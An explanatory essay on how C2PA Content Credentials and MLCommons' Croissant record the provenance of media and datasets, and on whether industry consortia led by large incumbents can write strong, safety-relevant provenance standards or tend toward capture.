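# Membership, voting and capture in the consortia that set AI provenance standards

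## Provenance standards and the consortia that write them

A provenance standard is a set of technical rules for recording where a piece of digital content or a dataset came from and what people and software have done to it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media organisations, writes the main standard for images, video, audio and documents. Its records are known publicly as Content Credentials. MLCommons publishes Croissant, a format for datasets used to train and test AI models. Both are private bodies whose members include large companies that make AI models, editing software and chips. Some of these companies would bear the cost of any strict rule.

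### One image, from generator to viewer

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) works through an example in which someone types a prompt into an imaginary image generator, Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5, and saves the resulting picture.

When the tool saves the file, it writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the image. Two are compulsory. The first lists the actions taken, in this case only "created", with the time (14:30 UTC on 15 March 2026), the name of the tool and a code meaning that a trained model made the whole image. The code comes from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news industry body. The second is the hard binding, a cryptographic hash. This is a short string that software computes from the bytes of the file, and it changes if anyone alters those bytes. The calculation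 skips the part of the file where the tool will store the record.

The tool can also add an AI-disclosure assertion, which can name the model and indicate how closely a human supervised the work, though the only required field is the type of model. It can record the prompt, any reference images and the random seed too. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data and advises developers to get the consent of whoever wrote them.

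Next the tool builds a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash for each, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this claim. A certificate ties the key to a named organisation, by the method web browsers use to check a site's identity. The certificate usually does not name the person who typed the prompt. According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, the signature comes from the vendor of the software or hardware, and naming a person takes a separate assertion.

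The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential. The tool embeds the manifest in the image file or stores it separately. If the user then opens the image in a C2PA-capable editor, the editor adds a second manifest, which begins with an "opened" action and refers to the first. An image that has passed through several such tools therefore has a chain of manifests.

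Software called a validator then reads the chain. It checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against a list of issuers that C2PA accepts. It recomputes the hashes of the assertions and of the image and compares them with the stored values. If everything matches, the validator can show the viewer that Fabrikam's tool signed a statement that the image is AI-generated.

All of this depends on the manifest reaching the viewer. A social media platform can read the manifest and label the picture, or it can lose the manifest. In a paper answering common questions about the standard, C2PA (2025) acknowledged that platforms without support for Content Credentials may routinely remove or corrupt them, often when resizing or recompressing an image for display. Its implementation guidance for an early version, 1.3, called complete removal of a manifest "not recommended" and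 noted that stripping metadata was common industry practice.

As a partial remedy, the maker of an image can keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and link it to the image with a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark in the image or a fingerprint computed from its visible content. A viewer's software can then look up the lost manifest. Soft binding is optional, and because fingerprints match near-duplicates as well as exact copies, C2PA recommends that a person check the result.

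### What a valid record cannot prove

A valid Content Credential can contain a false statement. C2PA states that validation establishes that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer's certificate traces back to a trusted list. If Fabrikam's tool had labelled its synthetic picture as a camera photograph and signed that label, the hashes and the signature would still have matched. The only safeguards against this are the checks on who may sign. Even an accurate record has limits, since a genuine camera photograph may show a staged scene.

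The absence of an AI label is weak evidence that a picture is a photograph. Use of the standard is voluntary, many tools write no provenance record, and a record can be lost later. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose a generator that writes no records, or delete the record afterwards.

The benefit to the public therefore seems to depend less on the cryptography than on two commercial decisions: whether the makers of generators attach records by default, and whether platforms keep and display them. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* describes a marketing tool that automatically attaches the metadata to every image it generates, and cites new transparency laws as a reason. A specification can require such behaviour, recommend it or leave it out, so it matters who writes the specification.

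### Records for datasets

Developers also need provenance for datasets, so that they know who collected the data, under what licence, and how it was filtered. MLCommons released Croissant in March 2024 to give such descriptions a common machine-readable format, according to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit.

A Croissant description is a structured text file separate from the data. The example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) describes PASS, a large collection of images that contain no people. It starts with the dataset's name, licence and web address. It then lists the files to download, each with a checksum (a hash of the file's content), and explains the fields of each entry: the image, its identifier and the date it was taken. Every description must also name the creator and the publication date. Checksums are optional, but MLCommons strongly recommends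 them for datasets with numbered versions.

Version 1.1 of Croissant, from January 2026, added provenance proper. It uses a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body behind many web standards, to link a dataset to its sources, the processing steps and the people or software responsible. The metadata can also include terms of use, such as "Non-Commercial Use", in a form that software can check before using the data. MLCommons (2026) put the number of datasets with Croissant metadata at 700,000. That figure covers all Croissant metadata, so it does not show how many datasets record their sources and processing.

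The two formats differ most in how they tie a record to what it describes. C2PA requires a signature and a hash in every manifest. Croissant's mandatory fields include neither, so a reader relies mainly on the website that publishes the description. Croissant serves developers, auditors and their software, while a Content Credential is ultimately meant for anyone looking at a picture. The formats overlap somewhat, since a C2PA manifest can point to the dataset behind a model and store hashes of it.

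### The bodies behind the standards

C2PA and MLCommons are consortia, private bodies in which organisations sign an agreement, often pay a fee, and write specifications together. A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), works through national members and is recognised by governments. A multi-stakeholder forum, such as the Partnership on AI, brings companies together with charities and academics and issues voluntary guidance.

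Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a maker of photo-verification technology, founded C2PA in February 2021. It took over the technical work of two earlier projects, the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, led by Microsoft and the BBC (C2PA, 2021). C2PA is legally a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit in the Linux Foundation family, and it produces the Content Credentials specification. By July 2026 it had more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

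MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a benchmark from 2018 that measures how fast computer systems run machine learning. Google's *From MLPerf to MLCommons* (2020) dates the consortium's launch to December 2020. Clarke's *Open engineering consortium for machine learning formed from MLPerf* lists representatives from Alibaba, Facebook, Google, Intel and Nvidia, and one Harvard professor, on the founding board. MLCommons' *Get Involved* shows that benchmarks are still its main work, with Croissant among its data projects.

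The Partnership on AI dates from 2016. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, a coalition from technology companies, civil society and universities set it up, with early grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind. The Partnership publishes recommendations, including a voluntary framework on synthetic media.

Several companies have supported more than one of the three consortia. Microsoft helped to found C2PA and to fund the Partnership on AI, Intel was present at the start of both C2PA and MLCommons, and Google and Facebook (now Meta) backed both MLCommons and the Partnership. Only C2PA writes a content provenance specification in the strict sense, with a file format, rules for the tools that write records and rules for the validators that read them. Evidence about how the other two govern themselves is therefore useful mainly for comparison.

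### Fair process and the terms of the dispute

United States federal policy offers a yardstick for such bodies, and it looks at their procedures, whatever they call themselves. OMB (2016), the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies in its Circular A-119 to prefer "voluntary consensus standards" to standards that the government writes for itself. To qualify, a standards body needs a process with five attributes:

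- Openness: interested parties get meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination and under transparent procedures.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections and resolves conflicts impartially.
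- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, which need not be unanimity, after a fair hearing of comments and objections.

Many standards bodies define consensus a little more strictly, as general agreement without sustained opposition. OMB also asks agencies to consider whether fees and modes of participation keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. But the Circular governs agencies, not consortia, so a consortium that lacks one of the five attributes breaks no rule. An agency may still use that consortium's standard where no suitable consensus standard exists.

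It is unclear how much criteria such as openness and balance can measure. In *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) traced requirements of this kind to several sources, including antitrust law, trade law and public procurement. Contreras (2019) had already observed, in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, that the criteria lack a generally accepted definition and that bodies apply them differently. Balance is the hardest to define because "dominating" has no set numerical meaning. ANSI (2021), the American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, gives the traditional thresholds. No interest category should make up more than a third of the deciding group for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other. Openness does not secure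 balance, because a body can admit everyone who applies and still leave the decisions to a few large firms.

Those decisions often depend on a single word. Text is normative if it binds anyone who claims to follow the standard. The C2PA specification (2026) follows the usual convention in technical standards, in which "must" and "shall" mark a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. It requires the hard binding, recommends marking which region of a picture an AI tool altered, and makes naming the model optional. Guidance documents, including the one with the Fabrikam example, are entirely non-normative. A committee can therefore keep a protective feature in the standard but remove most of its force by changing "shall" to "should".

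Here, a safety-relevant standard is one whose requirements protect the public or vulnerable users even where they burden implementers. An example would be a rule that every platform must preserve and display Content Credentials, which would help viewers but oblige platforms to rebuild the systems that process their images. An incumbent is a company already strong in the market that a standard would affect. Capture means steering a body's decisions away from its public purpose and towards the interests of the firms they affect. Those firms' participation alone is not capture. An incumbent may argue for a weak rule because it thinks a strong one would not work or because the weak rule serves its interests, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

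People disagree about whether consortia whose most powerful members are incumbents can write safety-relevant provenance standards. One view is that they can, and are best placed to, because the companies that build cameras, generators and platforms know what is feasible and are more likely to adopt rules they helped write. A second view is that the largest members control the result, so a protection survives only while it burdens them little. A third view accepts that consortia will do the work and seeks a remedy in their rules on who holds the votes, what a seat costs and who can block a decision.

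## The case for letting industry consortia set the standard

Content Credentials depend on many companies, none of which has to take part. C2PA (2025) aims for "global, opt-in, adoption" of its specifications by a wide range of individuals, organisations and devices. Supporters of letting consortia write the standard therefore argue that a strict standard that Google, Sony and TikTok ignored would protect fewer people than a looser one that they built into their products.

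### The companies that have to build it in

C2PA has recruited companies at every step from creating media to showing it to people. According to C2PA's *Membership*, the Steering Committee that governs the project includes Google and OpenAI, which make AI generators, as well as the camera maker Sony and the social media platform TikTok. Canon, Fujifilm and Leica are General Members, one level down. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) reports that the wider network Adobe leads has more than 3,700 members, including AI platforms, social media platforms, civil society groups and all of the "Big Five" camera makers.

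The members put the argument in much the same terms. When OpenAI joined the Steering Committee in May 2024, its vice-president Anna Makanju credited C2PA with "bringing the industry together to advance shared standards" (C2PA, 2024). When TikTok joined in July 2026, C2PA's chair, Clement Wolf, said that bringing TikTok's experience with labelling to the committee would "help accelerate our collective work" (C2PA, 2026).

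The order of events only partly supports the claim that a say in the standard encourages a company to adopt it. Google's case is consistent with the claim. When Google joined the steering committee in February 2024, it was still "actively exploring" how to use Content Credentials in its products, according to C2PA. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* records that Google's Pixel 10 phone shipped with them in 2025. But OpenAI was already attaching Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model before it joined the committee, and TikTok used them while still a General Member, so evidently neither company needed a committee seat to adopt the standard.

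Supporters also argue that these companies have knowledge that standards writers need. In its charter, C2PA promises specifications informed by "scenarios, workflows and requirements gathered from industry experts" and partner organisations. For example, the hard binding needs a finished file, which a live broadcast does not have. Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) announced in February, added support for live streams, and it is hard to see how anyone could have designed that well without help from people who run broadcasting systems. But this expertise is mostly about what is feasible, and a camera engineer has no special insight into what happens to a journalist's source whose location appears in a photograph's metadata.

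### Royalty-free patents

Even if a specification is free to read, a company that owns a patent on something it requires can charge everyone who follows it, or sue them. C2PA deals with this in its membership agreement. An earlier version of that agreement, from the Joint Development Foundation, used a royalty-free licence that W3C wrote for web standards. The Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) tightened the rules for excluding patents from this kind of licence.

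A company that makes editing software and owns a patent on a way of storing hashes can join C2PA without having to license anything. Under the policy of W3C (2004), the duty to license begins when the company joins a working group, the committee that drafts the text. The duty covers "essential claims", the parts of the company's patents that nobody can avoid infringing when they implement the normative text. If engineers can meet the requirement another way, the company does not have to license the patent. Optional features count as normative unless the text marks them as informative.

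The licence must be available to anyone in the world, member or not, without a royalty or fee. The company may ask users to license their own essential patents in return, and it may suspend the licence of a user who sues it over such patents.

The company can still hold a patent back, but it has to act early. Once the working group approves a draft, the company has 30 days to identify the patent and the passage it affects. It cannot hold back a patent that covers its own contribution to the text, unless it withdrew that contribution within 30 days of submitting it. It also cannot wait for a later draft if the relevant passage was already there during an earlier window. The Steering Committee may not consider the draft for final approval until the 30 days are over, which gives the working group a chance to design around the patent. C2PA must publish any valid exclusions with the finished specification.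 A patent that the company fails to mention falls under the licence, and leaving the group does not cancel the licensing promise for material already in a draft.

Small implementers gain the most from royalty-free licensing. Large technology companies can settle patent disputes by trading licences with one another, but two people writing a camera app have nothing to trade and cannot afford to negotiate with every patent holder in the consortium. Under royalty-free terms, they get the same licence as Microsoft.

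The promise is also fairly generous for the industry. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, recorded the policies of nearly 60 bodies as of October 2002. Only 9% required royalty-free licences, while 63% asked for "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow a fee. The figures are old, but they suggest that powerful companies will sometimes give up revenue to get a standard adopted. The promise does not bind patent holders who never join the working group. It also affects only the cost of using the standard, and a specification that is free to implement can still require very little of those who adopt it.

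### Speed

The Joint Development Foundation tells prospective projects that it helps them "start quickly and operate efficiently". It supplies ready-made legal agreements and a corporate structure, so founders do not have to negotiate their own, and a project can begin once two Steering Committee members have signed. A formal standards body, by contrast, has to win the support of its national members.

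C2PA's early record supports the claim that consortia work quickly. C2PA's *News* dates its founding to February 2021, its first public draft to September of that year and its first full specification to January 2022. Eleven months is quick, but C2PA inherited technical work from two earlier projects, so the full development time was longer. Supporters do not describe the work since then as fast. The Content Authenticity Initiative calls open, cross-industry collaboration "slow, frustrating and rewarding in turns" and says that it required compromise. It defends the delay as necessary for adoption, which is a different argument for consortia than speed.

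A consortium can also publish a standard first and seek formal recognition afterwards. Slides by C2PA (2024) show that it sent version 2.1 of its specification to an ISO committee for fast-track adoption. This gives national bodies some say, but presumably less than they would have had if the standard were drafted from scratch.

### Why a consortium might not simply serve its sponsors

The arguments so far explain why companies should take part, but not why they would write standards that benefit anyone else. One answer from economists is that nobody will trust the standards of a body known for favouring its sponsors.

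*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models standard setting as a game with three stages. A sponsor, a company that wants others to adopt its technology, picks a standards body. The body studies the technology and endorses it or refuses. Potential users then decide whether to adopt it.

In Chiao and colleagues' version, the value of the technology to users is *U = a + b + c*. Everyone can see *a*, the apparent strength of the proposal, but only the standards body learns *b*, its hidden quality. *c* stands for concessions by the sponsor, such as free patent licences. Users adopt the technology if they expect *U* to be at least zero. The body endorses it if *U + απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight the body gives that profit. A body with a high *α* is friendly to sponsors, so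 users learn less from its endorsement.

Suppose, as an invented example that ignores concessions, that *b* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10 and that the sponsor earns 10 if users adopt. For a technology with *a* = −2, users need to believe that *b* is at least 2 on average. A body with *α* = 0.8 rejects everything with a *b* below −6, so the average of what remains is exactly 2, and the sponsor has an 80% chance of endorsement. For a weaker technology, with *a* = −4, users need an average of 4. The body must then reject everything below −2, which requires an *α* of 0.6 and reduces the sponsor's chance to 60%.

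A sponsor with a weaker technology therefore has to face a tougher body. It can partly offset this weakness by making concessions to users. If it gives users something worth 2 to them at a cost of 1 to itself, it again needs a cut-off of only −6, and its expected profit rises from 6 to 7.2. In the full model, the sponsor chooses the body and the concessions together, and a sponsor with a weak technology chooses both a tougher body and larger concessions. Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on these private choices when a standard is mildly attractive.

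Chiao and colleagues looked for this pattern in their sample. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and being founded after 1995. Friendlier bodies did demand less of sponsors, with a correlation of −0.53 between friendliness and demands. Bodies that required royalty-free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness scale, compared with 1.6 for the rest. This is a correlation across a few dozen organisations, and the scoring is crude, as the economists acknowledge. C2PA would get a point for its founding date but none for its voting rule.

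However, the model's prediction depends on there being enough bodies to choose from. When there are only a few, a sponsor-friendly body may have to demand large concessions to be credible, while a user-friendly one may ask for little in order to attract strong technologies, so the expected pattern can disappear or reverse. When Chiao and colleagues divided their sample by the number of other bodies in the same technical field, the link was clearly stronger in the crowded fields. In one set of regressions, three of the four indicators of sponsor-friendliness were statistically significant in crowded fields, and none was in sparse fields.

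Content provenance seems to have few competing standards. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes JPEG Trust, a related standard for images, as an extension of the C2PA ecosystem. Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony all sit on one committee, so a rival body would struggle to find implementers of similar weight. But some of the largest members have their own alternatives, such as Google's SynthID watermark, so they can threaten to leave more credibly than other members can.

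A deeper difficulty with applying the model here is that its "users" are whoever adopts the standard, which for provenance includes the platforms that would have to preserve and display the records. People who see a fake photograph don't adopt the standard, so they can't threaten to switch to a rival one. A body competing for platforms might well attract them by requiring less of them, which would leave viewers worse off. The theory gives a decent reason to expect low patent costs and a fairly neutral host, but much less reason to expect strong protection for the public.

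### The preference in US policy

Supporters can also point out that the US government has favoured private standards for three decades. The preference in OMB's Circular dates back to the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and is meant to avoid duplicating work the private sector has already done. In an example from The Auditor, an agency that needs rules for environmental management should use the existing ISO 14001 instead of writing its own.

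The approach extends to new AI standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a federal programme for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists "Facilitating Industry-led Standards" among the programme's main aims. Under that aim, NIST contributes voluntary guidelines that inform the industry's work.

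This supports private standards in general, and only partly supports consortia. The preference depends on a fair process, and The Auditor notes that the bodies it favours are typically national and international ones. It does not rank C2PA above ISO. Some people outside industry see a narrower role for consortia. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (Huang and Siddarth, 2023) proposed that consortia fund organisations that monitor AI models, set standards and audit compliance, which would not necessarily give the consortia control over what those organisations write.

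### Consent and veto

If a standard is useless without the implementers' consent, the implementers have a veto. Suppose a working group proposes that platforms must display every valid Content Credential, and the largest platforms object. Anyone who thinks a rule is useless if platforms ignore it has to soften this one. The final text will then be close to what the most reluctant of the essential companies can accept. Softening the rule does not guarantee adoption either. Under C2PA's earlier agreement, no member was "obligated to announce or market any products or services" based on the project.

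Defenders can reply that the veto exists because the standard is voluntary, since a platform can ignore a text from ISO or a charity just as easily. In a consortium, the objection at least comes up before publication, while engineers can still look for a cheaper design. Defenders can also cite the practitioners interviewed by Chiao and colleagues, who thought that bodies deciding by consensus or supermajority, as C2PA does, were much less prone to endorse a sponsor than those deciding by simple majority. A high threshold makes it harder for one company to push its own technology through, but it makes it equally hard to pass a protective rule that several companies dislike.

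The point about voluntary standards holds only while companies are free to ignore them. If a law requires platforms to follow a standard, they can no longer ignore a strict version after publication, so they have a strong reason to veto it in committee.

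## The case that the largest members control the result

Critics of consortia object to more than the veto. They think the largest members also choose whom to invite, write the early drafts and leave things out, so the final text seldom contains anything those members would want to veto. The theory behind this view comes from economists who studied government regulation, and needs some adjustment to fit a private body.

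### Stigler's trucks

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was how American railways responded to trucks. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

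Stigler then compared the weight limits across the 48 states. They were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

The public loses such contests because it is badly organised. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group organises more easily than a large, scattered one. Provenance has a similar structure. The engineer Sean Goedecke points out that a C2PA manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a social network. A few companies would pay that cost, while each person who looks at pictures online would benefit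 only slightly.

The analogy is imperfect because Stigler's industries wanted the state's power to coerce, which C2PA lacks unless a law requires its standard. But a consortium may favor large firms more than a government would, because it does not have to give small firms extra influence. Stigler thought that politics gave small firms more influence than the market did. Under the original oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

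### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture far too readily. They discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that such a commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

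Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is stricter than most, since the steering must be both deliberate and repeated. To establish capture, a critic has to:

- define the public interest in a way that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

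Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited from a rule is not enough to prove capture, since an industry can gain from a mistake or from a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it in the United States. According to Stigler, the board had not admitted any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find proof that the airlines caused the policy elusive.

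Carpenter and Moss also correct two assumptions that come from Stigler. He was mostly concerned with rules that keep out competitors, whereas they describe a "corrosive" form of capture in which firms weaken the rules that cost them money. The complaint that C2PA requires too little of platforms is of this kind. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. If it is weak, the public is still better off than with no regulation. A specification that favours a consortium's largest members could likewise be better than none, so proof of capture would not by itself be a reason to abandon C2PA.

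The test is awkward to apply to a consortium. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that, for government agencies, one could take the public interest from statutes. C2PA has no statute, and its founders wrote its charter. A critic would probably do better to pick a concrete outcome, such as whether someone who sees an AI-generated picture on a large platform can find out that it is AI-generated.

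A shift in policy is also harder to show in a consortium than in an agency. An agency has an earlier policy to compare with, but a consortium founded by incumbents might favour them from its first draft onward. Its standard then has to be compared with a stricter draft that the working group weakened, or with an outsider's proposal that it turned down.

People may disagree about what even a full record shows. Bratton (2007), in *Private Standards, Public Governance*, studied the private board that writes American accounting rules. Bratton argued that what some see as capture can also be "responsiveness", and that the board served the public by taking seriously the accounting firms' need for standards they could audit.

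### Why well-resourced firms tend to win

Evidence about how companies influence private rules comes mostly from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports a survey of standards managers and experts in five industries in the United States and four European countries, with 1,385 responses. When asked what helped a firm to change a proposed standard before it became final, respondents rated getting involved early highest by far.

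ISO and IEC committees settle the scope and basic principles of a standard first and the details later, and they cannot return to a settled issue unless members reject the draft outright. A company that hears of a proposal early can work out what it would cost and steer it while the basic design is still open. Doing so also takes money for travel and staff who can spare the time, which the largest members are more likely to have.

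Expertise matters too, because an objection can hold up consensus only if it comes with a technical rationale. Committees have overruled objections that lacked one. A charity that thinks a design could expose a journalist's source would therefore have to make an engineering argument against it. Büthe and Mattli note that non-commercial interests tend to be under-represented in standards bodies generally.

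However, Büthe and Mattli's results do not support a simple theory that the biggest firms win. New proposals differed from American firms' existing practice more often than from European firms' practice. Their explanation is that hundreds of American standards bodies compete and guard information, while each European country usually has one body that passes on information quickly and presents a single position. They concluded in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that influence in these organisations does not depend on the economic power of states. Money seems necessary for influence but not sufficient. They studied formal standards bodies, so the advantage of well-resourced firms is not limited to consortia.

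A consortium's dependence on its large members may matter as much as those members' skill in committee. In *Accountability in accounting?*, Mattli and Büthe argue that a private rule-maker acts for several principals, and that its behaviour depends on how much it needs each of them for money, for its operations and for making effective rules. A consortium needs its large members for all three, whereas viewers supply none of them.

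### Channels of influence

Schaetz and Thylstrup (2026) apply this kind of argument directly to C2PA. In *Critical AI and infrastructural governance*, they argue that large technology companies use "convening power", the ability to bring other organisations together around a project, to shape how provenance works. On their account, the standards let these companies demonstrate a commitment to "responsible AI" in order to pre-empt regulation, while the companies build an infrastructure that reinforces their existing dominance. These conclusions appear in a conference abstract that does not set out the evidence, so it is better to treat them as hypotheses. They also combine several kinds of influence that would produce different evidence.

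C2PA's six founders presumably settled its aims before anyone else could join. Admission records could show whether they turned critics away or let them in only after the main design decisions, which a long membership list would not show. Even seats for civil society may mean less than they appear to. Courtney Radsch, in testimony to Canada's parliament published by openparliament.ca, said that big technology companies fund most of the civil society groups working on technology policy. The charge of exclusion would be weaker if outsiders had joined early and changed the design. One outside group, the human rights organization WITNESS, has worked inside C2PA.

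Even those who become members may have little say over the agenda. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), which calls C2PA the leading standards body on provenance, recommends that the Steering Committee review feedback from other members, researchers, civil society and the public. This would give these groups a hearing, but the committee would still decide what to do with their comments. One could test whether the committee controls the agenda by comparing how often proposals from Steering Members and from everyone else reach the published text. The comparison would miss ideas that people never proposed because they expected to lose.

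The voting rules show who can block a text, but whether anyone has done so is harder to establish. The best evidence would be a draft that was weakened after a named company objected to it. A long run of unanimous votes proves little, because a chair who knows that several large members oppose a proposal will not call a vote on it.

Readers can at least see what a specification omits or makes optional. If someone steals a camera's private key, the issuer can revoke the matching certificate, but this protects viewers only if their software checks for revocation. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found that C2PA makes the check optional and forbids one common method, a published list of revoked certificates. They report that C2PA forbids these lists out of concern for privacy, but argue that the lists are better for privacy than the one method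 it allows.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is decent evidence that a protection is weaker than it could be, but no evidence that a company intended to weaken it. Showing intent would require earlier drafts, the comments on them and the name of whoever proposed the change. Some omissions may also benefit the public. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* discusses how C2PA moved identity outside its core specifications. This may help people who film police violence, since the core record does not have to name them.

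Strict rules can also help incumbents if rivals find them harder to afford. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller American banks to close or sell up. For provenance, the comparable costs would be certificates, secure storage for keys and conformance checks. Testing the argument would require evidence of what these cost the developers of a two-person camera app, whether such developers give up, and whether a cheaper rule would have protected viewers equally well. C2PA's royalty-free patent terms are evidence against the argument.

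Critics can read a lenient rule as evidence that incumbents wanted to save money and a strict one as evidence that they wanted to exclude rivals. If they accept both readings, no rule could count against the theory that the largest members control the result. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every policy redistributes income, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". To avoid this problem, critics have to say in advance what a rule that served the public would look like.

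A voluntary standard could also delay legislation. Mattli and Büthe (2005), in *Global Private Governance*, explain that governments hand rule-making to private bodies because the governments lack the expertise, which is expensive to maintain, and because delegation lets politicians avoid blame. An existing consortium makes it easier for a government to wait. The proof would be lobbying papers or ministers' statements that cite C2PA as a reason not to legislate, followed by a weaker bill or none.

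So far, events do not fit this theory very well. The EU and California have labelling laws. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, whose author works for a provenance company, reports that compliance with them is converging on C2PA. In Canada, the Cultural Policy Hub held a workshop in April 2026 on how a voluntary code could set standards for future regulation. A private standard may therefore make a law easier to write, but in that case the companies behind the standard have in effect written part of the law.

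### Public requirements, private technique

These critics favour letting public authorities decide what a provenance system must achieve and leaving private bodies to work out how. For instance, a legislature might require large platforms to tell viewers when an image is AI-generated, and engineers would choose between metadata and watermarks.

One basis for this division is ordoliberalism, a German school of economic thought that *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (Wörsdörfer, 2023) applies to AI. Ordoliberals want a strong state that stands above special interests and enforces the rules of the market without taking part in it.

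*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes the underlying problem as two deficits. Governments have a "technical deficit" because they struggle to turn legal duties into technical requirements quickly. Relying on industry standards creates a "democratic deficit" because companies end up making choices about values that should belong to accountable public institutions.

In their proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum frequency of illegal content online, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the government audits the regulators to check that they achieve the outcome. Support for public control over requirements also comes from within the industry, since Clark works at the AI company Anthropic.

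In practice, requirements are hard to separate from technique. For example, C2PA's decision about whether software should check for revoked certificates involved a choice between security and privacy as well as engineering.

The EU's AI Act has a similar division of labour, and critics think it delegates too much. The Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in courts and education. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, works out the detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) observes that JTC 21's members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups may take part, but few do, often because they lack resources or do not know about it. The committee's work also leaves important choices to developers. The standard gives metrics and methods for accuracy but sets no minimum that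 a system must meet before it can be sold.

If standardisation fails, the European Commission can issue its own binding technical rules, called "common specifications". This should weaken the companies' veto, since those that block a standard in committee may get a text they like even less. But the threat works only if companies believe the Commission could write a competent specification.

### The costs of public control

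The EU's high-risk standards also show how slow this can be. The Commission formally requested them in May 2023, and three years later Gardhouse and colleagues still expected them only in the last quarter of 2026. The delay was a key reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. C2PA was much faster, although its task was narrower. But the slow bodies in the EU were private ones answering the Commission's request, so the delay is weak evidence about how quickly the Commission would work alone.

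Governments' lack of expertise is probably the more serious problem. As Mattli and Büthe point out, a government that delegates because it lacks technical knowledge will also have trouble noticing the private body's mistakes. It would also need that knowledge to set good requirements. Public consultation wouldn't help much if only the companies could understand the drafts.

States also have their own interests. Büthe and Mattli describe a 1986 Japanese standard that set design rules for skis, which no foreign manufacturer met. Japan's young ski industry had asked for the standard, and the official justification was that Japanese snow was different. A government might want provenance records to name the people who make images, for reasons that have little to do with fakes.

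Public rule-making is open to capture as well. Mattli and Woods (2009), in *The politics of global regulation*, argue that small groups of powerful firms can capture both public and private regulation, most easily at the global level. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, drew such suspicions even though independent experts chaired the nine-month process and more than a thousand stakeholders took part. Gardhouse and colleagues report that critics complained that several leading American developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text.

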